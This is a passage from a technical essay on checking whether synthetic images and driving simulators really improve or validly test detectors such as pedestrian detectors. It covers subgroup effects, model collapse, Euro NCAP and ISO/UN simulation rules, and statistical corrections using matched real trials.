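None of these checks shows that the synthetic images improve the detector. For that, engineers train it with them and without them, and test both versions on real images. The gain for group g is

gain(g) = miss rate without − miss rate with,

averaged over several training runs. The calculation has to be separate for each group, because an average can rise while a rare group fares worse:

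| Test pedestrians | Detected without synthetic data | Detected with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| 950 walking | 855 (90%) | 893 (94%) |
| 50 in wheelchairs | 35 (70%) | 25 (50%) |
| All 1,000 | 890 (89.0%) | 918 (91.8%) |

Overall detection improves by 2.8 points, but the detector now misses 50% of wheelchair users instead of 30%. This could happen if the synthetic images showed only people on foot, or wheelchairs of a kind that nobody uses.

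The comparison also has to rule out other causes of improvement. *Development of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence Training on Real and Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that reported gains may come from a larger dataset, class imbalance or pretraining on a large image collection. A good control is a third version of the detector, trained for equally long on repeated and augmented real images. If it performs as well as the version trained with synthetic images, the synthetic images gave no added benefit.

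Engineers should also set the influence of synthetic images separately from their number. In *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025), a weight α does this:

training error = α × error on real images + (1 − α) × error on synthetic images.

With the weight α fixed at 0.5, a team can use ten synthetic images for each real one without the synthetic images outweighing the real ones. Performance kept improving at that setting as the researchers added more synthetic images.

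### Results in driving and aviation

Zhu and colleagues trained 13 detectors on real images of Chinese country roads, then added rendered images at ratios of 1:0.5 and 1:1. At 1:0.5, five detectors improved, one stayed the same and seven got worse, and the average score fell from 70.0 to 69.5. At 1:1, 12 got worse and the average fell to 66.9. The researchers concluded that the smaller amount improves detection, which was true of their best detector but not of most of the others.

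Two features of the study limit what a carmaker can conclude from it. All the real images, including the 517 used for testing, came from 145 minutes of video recorded in a single county. The results for each type of object cover only the 1:0.5 mixture, so readers can't tell whether the synthetic images helped with pedestrians or with the hardest objects, such as railings.

Synthetic images helped far more in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025). The team had 1,000 real daytime images, many of them nearly alike, from 19 airports. They added 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane, half showing night scenes, and tested the detector on real images from eight other airports.

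The table gives average precision out of 100. The studies calculate it differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Real images | Synthetic images added | Real only | With synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural driving, YOLO11m detector | 4,200 | 2,100 | 73.3 | 75.8 |
| Rural driving, YOLO11m detector | 4,200 | 4,200 | 73.3 | 70.7 |
| Rural driving, RT-DETR-L detector | 4,200 | 2,100 | 73.6 | 69.2 |
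| Runways by day | 1,000 | 10,000 | 58.6 | 66.8 |
| Runways at night | 1,000 | 10,000 | 15.2 | 43.4 |

The gain at night is the best evidence here that a simulator can supply a condition missing from the real training data. It doesn't make the night images as good as real ones, since the night score is still 23 points below the daytime score. Chigot and colleagues give no night score for a detector trained only on simulated daytime images, so some of the gain may have come from the extra airports rather than the darkness.

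The two studies suggest that no single mixing ratio is best. Ten synthetic images per real one helped with runways, while one per real image harmed most of the driving detectors. The useful amount probably depends on how much the synthetic images add to the real ones. Choosing them well may matter more than their number. *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) used simulated driving results to decide which scenes to add, and did better on real benchmarks with fewer synthetic samples.

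Bougacha and colleagues found that a detector trained only on X-Plane images did poorly on images from their other four sources, and that training on all five gave the best average result. But Chigot and colleagues found that X-Plane images clearly helped with real runways, so images that transfer poorly to other generators can still be useful in the real world.

Synthetic images can reduce a model's precision even in small amounts. In *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026), adding 25% synthetic images to a set of 86 real photographs lowered average precision from 69.1 to 63.3 over four training runs. Single runs gave 36.5 at 100% and 56.7 at 200%. The large difference between these two results shows why one run per mixture is not enough.

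### Results in medical imaging

The broadest evidence comes from *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026), a review of 160 studies. Adding synthetic images to real ones raised recall, the share of true cases found, by a median of 5.3%. Replacing the real images altogether usually made models worse, with a median loss of 10.2% in how well they outlined structures. Only 60 of the studies had a low risk of bias, and researchers may be less likely to publish failures, so the typical gain is probably smaller than reported.

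Some studies report results for subgroups. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) combined 40,000 real image slices with 40,000 synthetic ones balanced across patient groups. It scored disease classifiers by the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The average score rose from 0.78, for a model trained on all 58,499 real slices, to 0.85 with the combined data. The worst subgroup's score improved from 0.17 to 0.31 but remained poor. Adding the same 40,000 synthetic slices to only 500 real ones made the classifier worse.

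The best amount of synthetic data can also depend on how accuracy is measured. For one model in *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping*, overall accuracy and average accuracy per class peaked at different amounts. Tuning for overall accuracy would have sacrificed some accuracy on the rarer disorders. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports that training on synthetic chest X-rays before real ones helped every demographic subgroup. The gap between the best and worst subgroups hardly narrowed on familiar data, but it narrowed by 16% on average on data from elsewhere.

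### Repeated training on generated data

When a generator trains on the output of an earlier one, rare cases can disappear first, and later generations can produce increasingly uniform output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024 and called it model collapse.

Rare cases can disappear by chance alone when each generator trains on the previous one's output. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 pedestrians, five of them in wheelchairs. A generator learns the proportions perfectly and draws 5,000 new pedestrians, which become the next generator's training set, and so on. The number of wheelchair users drifts up and down at random, and once it reaches zero it stays there. After ten rounds, there is about a 42% chance that none are left. Real generators also make errors, which add to the loss.

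Continuing to train on some real data largely prevents collapse. In the *Nature* experiments, a language model degraded only slightly when each round kept 10% of the original data. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared two approaches, replacing the existing data in each round and adding to them. In a simple linear model, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the data are replaced, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its value after the first round if they accumulate.

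That limit applies to average error, so a team still has to check its rare groups. It should also mark every synthetic image in its provenance records. Otherwise, someone may later mistake generated pedestrians for real ones and train the next generator on them.

### Whether a generator can know the missing cases

Teams mostly want synthetic data for cases they have rarely or never recorded, but a generator has had the least chance to learn those cases. If a generator learns only from dataset D, its output depends on the world only through D. The output cannot contain more information about the world than D does, by the data-processing inequality of information theory.

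Treating synthetic records as new observations leads to false confidence. SYNTHIA's *Testing Synthetic Data Where It Matters Most*, an article from a European health-data project, describes synthetic patients as a way to "substantially increase statistical power" in rare-disease research. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients and generates 900 more. The usual formula makes the uncertainty of an average about three times smaller (√10), although the hospital has collected no new patient data. Similarly, a team should not count generated wheelchair users towards a requirement for 66 different people. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) warns of this false confidence in facial recognition, where developers used synthetic faces to make an evaluation look more diverse.

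Generated images can still help without adding information, because they change the proportions of the training set and may make its contents easier to learn. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) separates this benefit from the harm caused by the generator's errors. Let ε be the distance between the generated and true distributions for one group, and w the generated share of that group's training samples. The distribution of those samples then differs from the true one by wε. This difference is half of ε with 500 real wheelchair users and 500 generated ones, but 99% of ε with five real and 495 generated. In the second case, ε itself is also likely to be larger because the generator had only five people to learn from. This may be why the synthetic slices did harm when only 500 real ones were available. Ma and colleagues therefore choose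 how many samples to generate for each group by testing on real samples, instead of always making the groups equal in size.

The main reply to the circularity argument is that a generator can learn from more than D. A simulator contains physics and expert knowledge. Its programmers know how runway lights look in the dark, so Chigot and colleagues could train a model for night landings without any real night images. A general-purpose image generator has learned from a vast collection of other images. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) used one to add carotid ultrasound images for underrepresented ages, which raised a model's AUROC for predicting age from 0.719 to 0.747, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

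Outside knowledge, such as the physics of a CT scanner, makes new cases possible but does not guarantee variety, which also requires different bodies to simulate. Kahaki and colleagues examined 1,000 head scans produced by simulating that physics. The simulated heads were all variations on one digital anatomy, and their scans covered only a narrow part of the brightness range found in scans of real patients.

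### A score that predicts gain or harm

Comparing models trained with and without synthetic data requires real images of the rare cases, but teams turn to synthetic data because they lack those images. A useful advance would be a score that predicts, without those images, whether synthetic data from any generator will help or harm detection of the real cases. Kahaki and colleagues are still studying how their measures relate to model performance, and they caution against setting universal pass marks.

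To test a candidate score, organisers could collect real footage of a rare group, such as wheelchair users at night, and keep it from everyone else. They would choose ten generators that the score's designers had never used, including renderers, editing tools and generative models. Training on data from five of them should reduce the miss rate for the group, and training on data from the other five should increase it, each by a clear margin over several runs. The designers would receive the synthetic data and the ordinary training set, and submit a prediction of whether each generator's data would raise or lower the miss rate.

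With no adversary, a reasonable target is at least nine correct predictions out of ten, which guessing would achieve about 1% of the time. The equal split matters because, if eight of the ten generators helped, a score that always predicted a gain would be right eight times. Repeating the test with other rare groups would show whether the score works beyond wheelchair users, but more generators would still need to be tested, since images from the same generator tend to share the same faults.

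## Validating simulators and generated scenes used as test evidence

Engineers also use simulators and generated scenes to test the finished detector, which is more demanding than using them for training. If the detector learns from synthetic training images that wheelchair users appear only on sunny pavements, a later test on real footage can expose the error. If the test scenes contain the same error, the detector passes, and the error may not be discovered until the detector is used on the road.

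Tuning a detector on simulated images makes simulator faults more harmful. If rendered pedestrians have slightly sharper outlines than real ones, a version of the detector that relies on sharp outlines will outscore one that relies on body shape, and the team will choose the worse detector. SMIRK's training and test images came from the same simulator, so a fault like this would have affected both and would not have shown up in the results.

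### From the camera to the whole car

The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between a model's behaviour on simulated inputs and on the matching real ones. It can arise at several points, because a virtual driving test links separate models of the sensors, the vehicle's motion and the surroundings, as Stadler, Montanari and colleagues (2022), in *A Credibility Assessment Approach for Scenario-Based Virtual Testing of Automated Driving Functions*, explain. Engineers can validate these in stages:

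1. **Sensor.** They point the real camera at test charts and lamps, render the same set-up, and compare noise, blur and glare.
2. **Detector.** They film a real scene, rebuild it in the simulator and run the same detector on both. This test is open-loop, because the detector's output has no effect on the next image.
3. **Vehicle.** They send the same brake commands to the real and simulated cars and compare how each slows down.
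4. **Whole system.** In a closed-loop test, the detector controls the brakes, and the braking changes what the camera sees next.

London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* gives an example of the first stage from London's employer, the simulation supplier rFpro. The company checked its simulated lighting, fog and clouds against theory, and its camera model against both theory and measurements.

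The earlier stages are still needed when the last one shows good agreement, because errors can cancel out. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h and the simulated detector registers a pedestrian 0.3 seconds too early, so braking starts 5 metres sooner. If the simulated brakes slow the car at 5.6 m/s² instead of the real 7 m/s², it needs about 5 metres more to stop, so it stops where the real car does. On a wet road the brake model would have a different error, and the two errors would no longer cancel.

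To make a matched run, engineers record the positions, speeds, light and road surface in a real test, recreate them in the simulator, and run the same version of the software. They should repeat the real test several times because a real car behaves slightly differently each time. If its impact speed varies by 0.5 m/s between repeats, a difference of 0.4 m/s between one real run and the simulation is not evidence of a simulator fault.

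### Euro NCAP's spot checks

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, accepts simulated results and checks a sample of them with physical tests. Under its *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), in use since January 2026, a carmaker first compares its simulation with its own physical tests, then submits predictions for a grid of scenarios. Euro NCAP picks scenarios from the grid at random and runs them with a real car. Because it picks them after receiving the predictions, the carmaker cannot tune the simulation to them.

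For pedestrians crossing the road, the provisional tolerances are 0.25 seconds for the time to collision when emergency braking starts, and 1 m/s for impact speed. The impact speed tolerance is needed because a small timing error can have a large effect on impact speed. At 60 km/h, a car covers 4.2 metres in 0.25 seconds. If the simulated car only just stops in time, a real car that brakes equally hard but starts 0.25 seconds later hits the pedestrian at about 28 km/h.

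The procedure gives little evidence about the detector, because carmakers may assume "perfect perception" in their simulations. The simulation then treats every object within the sensors' idealised field of view as existing with 100% certainty. In such a simulation, SMIRK would have braked for the construction worker every time. Only the physical tests could show that a detector misses people, and only if the test targets resembled the people it misses.

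The pass rules are also lenient. At least 75% of the spot checks in each group of scenarios must meet the criteria. With eight checks, a simulation outside the tolerances in 40% of cells would still have about a 32% chance of passing. For an extended range of tests, the only criterion is how closely the acceleration curves of the simulated and real cars match after software has aligned the moments when they start braking. A simulated car that brakes much earlier than the real one could therefore pass.

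A carmaker that fails the comparison may be able to simulate again. By then it knows the physical results, so better agreement on the same cells is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, and Euro NCAP would need to draw new cells. These rules may be adequate for a consumer rating, but a safety case that relies on simulated pedestrians needs stronger evidence.

### Equal failure rates with different failures

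A simulator can predict the right failure rate and still be wrong about which cases fail. Suppose engineers run 1,000 matched crossings:

| | Real car stops in time | Real car hits the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car stops in time | 905 | 45 |
| Simulated car hits the pedestrian | 45 | 5 |

The simulated car and the real car each fail in 50 of 1,000 crossings, so their average failure rates match exactly at 5%. But the simulator predicted only five of the 50 real failures. If the team fixes the cause of every simulated collision, the simulated failure rate falls to zero, while the real car still hits pedestrians in 45 of 1,000 crossings.

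The share of runs with the same outcome is not much better. It is 91% here, but a simulator that never predicted a collision would score 95%. Developers should therefore report the share of real failures that the simulator reproduced and the share of simulated failures that also occurred in the real runs.

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, announced in March 2025 that its simulator was 99.7% realistic, based on how closely simulated trucks followed the paths of real ones in matched scenes. This is useful evidence about ordinary driving, but an average can hide errors in rare scenes. If one scene in 200 requires emergency braking, and the simulated truck brakes while the real one does not, the average barely changes because the paths still match in the other 199.

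### Learned world models

Some self-driving companies now test with world models, neural networks that learn from recordings to generate what a car's sensors would detect next, given the car's actions. Wayve has developed a series called GAIA. Waymo announced a world model in February 2026 that generates camera and lidar data and can depict events its cars have never recorded.

World models can fail in ways that a conventional renderer does not. A renderer keeps a pedestrian in the scene until the program removes them, but a world model may let a half-hidden child fade away between frames, so the car drives on and the test records no collision. The world model may also have been trained on the same recordings as the detector, in which case the generated scenes could lack the same kinds of pedestrian that the detector has not learned to recognize. Because each random starting point can lead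 to a different continuation, engineers need to generate many versions of a scene to estimate how often the car would fail in it.

The best matched evidence I would expect a driving developer to imitate comes from robotics.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's robotics team compared a video world model's predictions with more than 1,600 real robot-arm trials and found that the model accurately predicted which versions of the control software would do better. This ranking is enough to choose between versions, but a safety claim also requires the failure rate.

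The Pittsburgh experiments on memorised streets suggest that re-rendered driving scenes may hide a weakness, since only the tests on recorded scenes showed a drop in performance. However, the two studies tested different models.

### ISO/PAS 34506 and the UN rules

ISO/PAS 34506:2026, introduced in October 2026, is the first international standard for deciding whether a driving simulator is good enough to use as evidence. It sets out a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments in both open-loop and closed-loop use. The scheme has three qualification levels, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. The table gives examples of what each level might involve for the pedestrian detector.

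| Level | Possible question for an assessor |
|---|---|
| Performance | Do simulated and real crossings have the same outcome, case by case? |
| Development process | Who checked the camera model, and has anyone changed it since? |
| Use | Is the team testing at night with a simulator validated only by day? |

The scheme grew out of research funded by Transport Canada. In an earlier paper, *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*, Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues checked their approach against physical tests on a Canadian track before writing a qualification procedure.

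The standard's scope (ISO, 2026) excludes validating individual models, such as those of sensors or vehicle dynamics, and judging the driving system's own performance. A team testing a camera-based detector therefore needs separate evidence for its camera model, the part most likely to determine whether a simulated pedestrian is as hard to see as a real one. Wayve, which contributed to the standard, told Highways News that it wants the standard extended to cover the latest simulation methods.

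The standard can support applications under UN Regulation 185, which covers the approval of automated driving systems, but does not replace the regulation's requirements. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that manufacturers must show that their virtual testing tools are credible and combine simulation with track tests and real-world trials. It said the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. But the United Nations (2026) treaty notice for Regulation 185, dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027.

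Global Technical Regulation 26 is the parallel text for countries that belong to a different treaty, including the United States. It does not bind manufacturers directly. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), each signatory is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of it into national law, and must give written reasons if it decides it cannot.

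London writes that the draft required manufacturers to document each simulator's limits, assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate its numerical error, and explain any mismatch with real results. The draft required quality to be proportionate to the risk but set no minimum accuracy. This is sensible for a rule covering many kinds of simulator, but two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

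Regulators are still working on the details. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a British paper on some requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal that would let assessors run their confirmatory tests virtually, provided the tests were within the simulator's scope and capability. Tests run on the manufacturer's own simulator would repeat that simulator's errors.

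Emergency braking systems in cars driven by a person fall under UN Regulation 152, not either of these regulations. dSPACE, a simulation supplier, reports that a UN committee approved an amendment in 2025 to allow virtual tests in the approval of these systems.

### Correcting simulated results with real trials

Matched runs can do more than pass or fail a simulator. They also measure its average error, which engineers can then remove from a much larger set of simulated results. With each failure counted as 1 and each pass as 0,

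corrected failure rate = average of all simulated cases + average of (real − simulated) over n matched cases.

Suppose a car fails in 4.0% of 100,000 simulated crossings. The team repeats 400 of those crossings on a track, and the real car fails in 22 of them, while the simulated car failed in 18. Adding the difference of 4/400, or 1.0 percentage point, to the simulated rate gives a corrected rate of 5.0%. If the real and simulated results disagreed in 12 of the 400 crossings, the 95% margin of error is about 1.7 points. Using the 400 real results alone would give a rate of 5.5%, with a margin of about 2.2 points.

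Statisticians have long used corrections like this. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to machine-learning predictions in a 2023 *Science* paper and called the method prediction-powered inference.

The benefit depends on how often the simulator and the real car disagree. At a failure rate of 5%, a single real result has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If a share d of matched cases disagree, half in each direction, the difference between real and simulated results has a variance of d. With enough simulated cases, each real trial is therefore worth 0.0475/d ordinary trials:

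| Agreement, case by case | Real failures that the simulator predicts | Value of one real trial |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0.5 trials |
| 97% | 70% | 1.6 trials |
| 99% | 90% | 4.8 trials |
| 99.5% | 95% | 9.5 trials |

The simulator in the first row has the correct failure rate but predicts none of the actual failures, and using it makes the estimate less precise than ignoring it. Engineers can avoid this by multiplying every simulated result in the formula by a weight. At 97% agreement, the best weight is about 0.68, which raises the value of a real trial from 1.6 to 1.9. For the simulator in the first row, the best weight is close to zero, so the estimate is almost as precise as it would be without the simulator.

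In practice, simulation has so far only modestly reduced the number of real trials needed. Apurva Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied prediction-powered inference to robot arms and needed a little over 20–25% fewer real trials, so each real trial was worth about 1.3 trials without simulation.

The most important assumption is that the matched cases represent the rest. Suppose 80% of the simulated crossings are by day and 20% at night, and the simulator underestimates the failure rate by 0.5 percentage points by day and 10 points at night. The right correction is 2.4 points (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 10), but a team that ran its matched tests only by day would add only 0.5 points. The team should choose the matched cases at random from the whole simulated set, or calculate separate corrections for day and night, with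 enough real trials for each.

The formula also requires that the trials are independent and that nobody changes the detector or simulator between the matched runs and the final estimate. A simulator tuned on the matched runs will agree with those runs better than with other cases. The simulated cases must also have the same mix of conditions as actual driving, because the correction cannot make up for too few night scenes.

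Rare failures are a harder problem. If the real car fails once in 10,000 crossings, 1,000 matched runs will probably include no failure. The measured difference is zero in every run, so the formula gives a correction of zero with no apparent uncertainty. By the zero-failure bound, the simulator could still be missing up to three failures in 1,000, 30 times the true rate. Ruling out a missed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 matched runs, as many as testing without a simulator would take.

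### Conditions with no real data

Simulators are most useful for events that nobody can safely stage, such as a child running in front of a fast car, but matched real and simulated runs are hardest to obtain for such events. Engineers have to decide how far evidence from other conditions applies to these events.

There is a good case for some extrapolation, because refusing it entirely would leave the most dangerous cases untested. The physics of braking and light does not change when a child replaces a dummy, so a simulator that is accurate for dummies at 30, 40 and 50 km/h is probably accurate for a child at 45. Engineers can also validate parts of an event separately. They can film real children walking in a safe place, test the brakes at high speed on an empty track, and combine the two in simulation.

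The argument against extrapolating a simulator's error to a new condition is that the condition may introduce a cause of failure that the simulator lacks. Suppose the simulator underestimates the miss rate by 0.5 points in dry weather, 1 point in drizzle and 1.5 points in moderate rain. The trend suggests about 2 points in heavy rain. But if heavy rain leaves a film of water on the lens that the simulator doesn't model, the real error could be 20 points, and tests in lighter rain would not have revealed it. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, simulators have known weaknesses in weather, complex road layouts, traffic behaviour and the look of materials.

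Engineers can test how well they predict a simulator's error in conditions where they have no real data. They set aside a condition for which they have real data, such as moderate rain, predict the simulator's error there from its errors in the other conditions, and compare the prediction with the measured error. If the predictions are usually wrong by a factor of three, they should allow for at least that much error when predicting for conditions they cannot test. This works only if the untested conditions are no more unusual than the ones they set aside.

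The size of the required safety margin is still undecided. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* describes a May 2026 workshop on virtual tests across UN vehicle rules. The workshop left uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels to be agreed. In practice, some of the missing evidence comes from public roads after approval. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that the EU's approval rules for automated driving never resolve the uncertainty beforehand and make the public subjects of a continuing experiment.

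### Predictions filed before the trials

Progress would mean that developers can record a simulator's predictions before real trials, including trials in new conditions, and that the results fall within the error they stated. Agreement found after the trials is weaker evidence because engineers can adjust a simulator until it reproduces known results.

An independent body could run such a test without an adversary. The developer would hand over frozen versions of the simulator and the detector. The body would then choose 50 conditions that the developer had never used for validation, such as a new dummy, headlight glare or a dirty lens, and plan 100 track runs in each. For each condition, the developer would submit a range that it was 95% confident would contain the number of failures.

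At least 45 of the 50 predicted ranges should contain the actual number of failures. A developer whose ranges each had a 95% chance of doing so would meet this target about 96% of the time, and one whose ranges each had an 80% chance would meet it only about 5% of the time. The organisers would also have to limit the width of the ranges, since a prediction of 0 to 100 failures in 100 runs is always right. The ranges can't be too narrow either, because the number of failures varies by chance. If the true failure rate is 5%, even a perfect simulator should predict about one to nine failures in 100 runs.

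The developer should also mark the individual runs it expects to fail. If 5% of runs fail, predicting 90% of those failures, with no more than one false prediction for every nine correct ones, would match the 99% agreement in the table above. Using dummies makes these failures harmless, but dummies vary less than people do, so several of the 50 conditions should change the dummy's clothes, size or way of moving.
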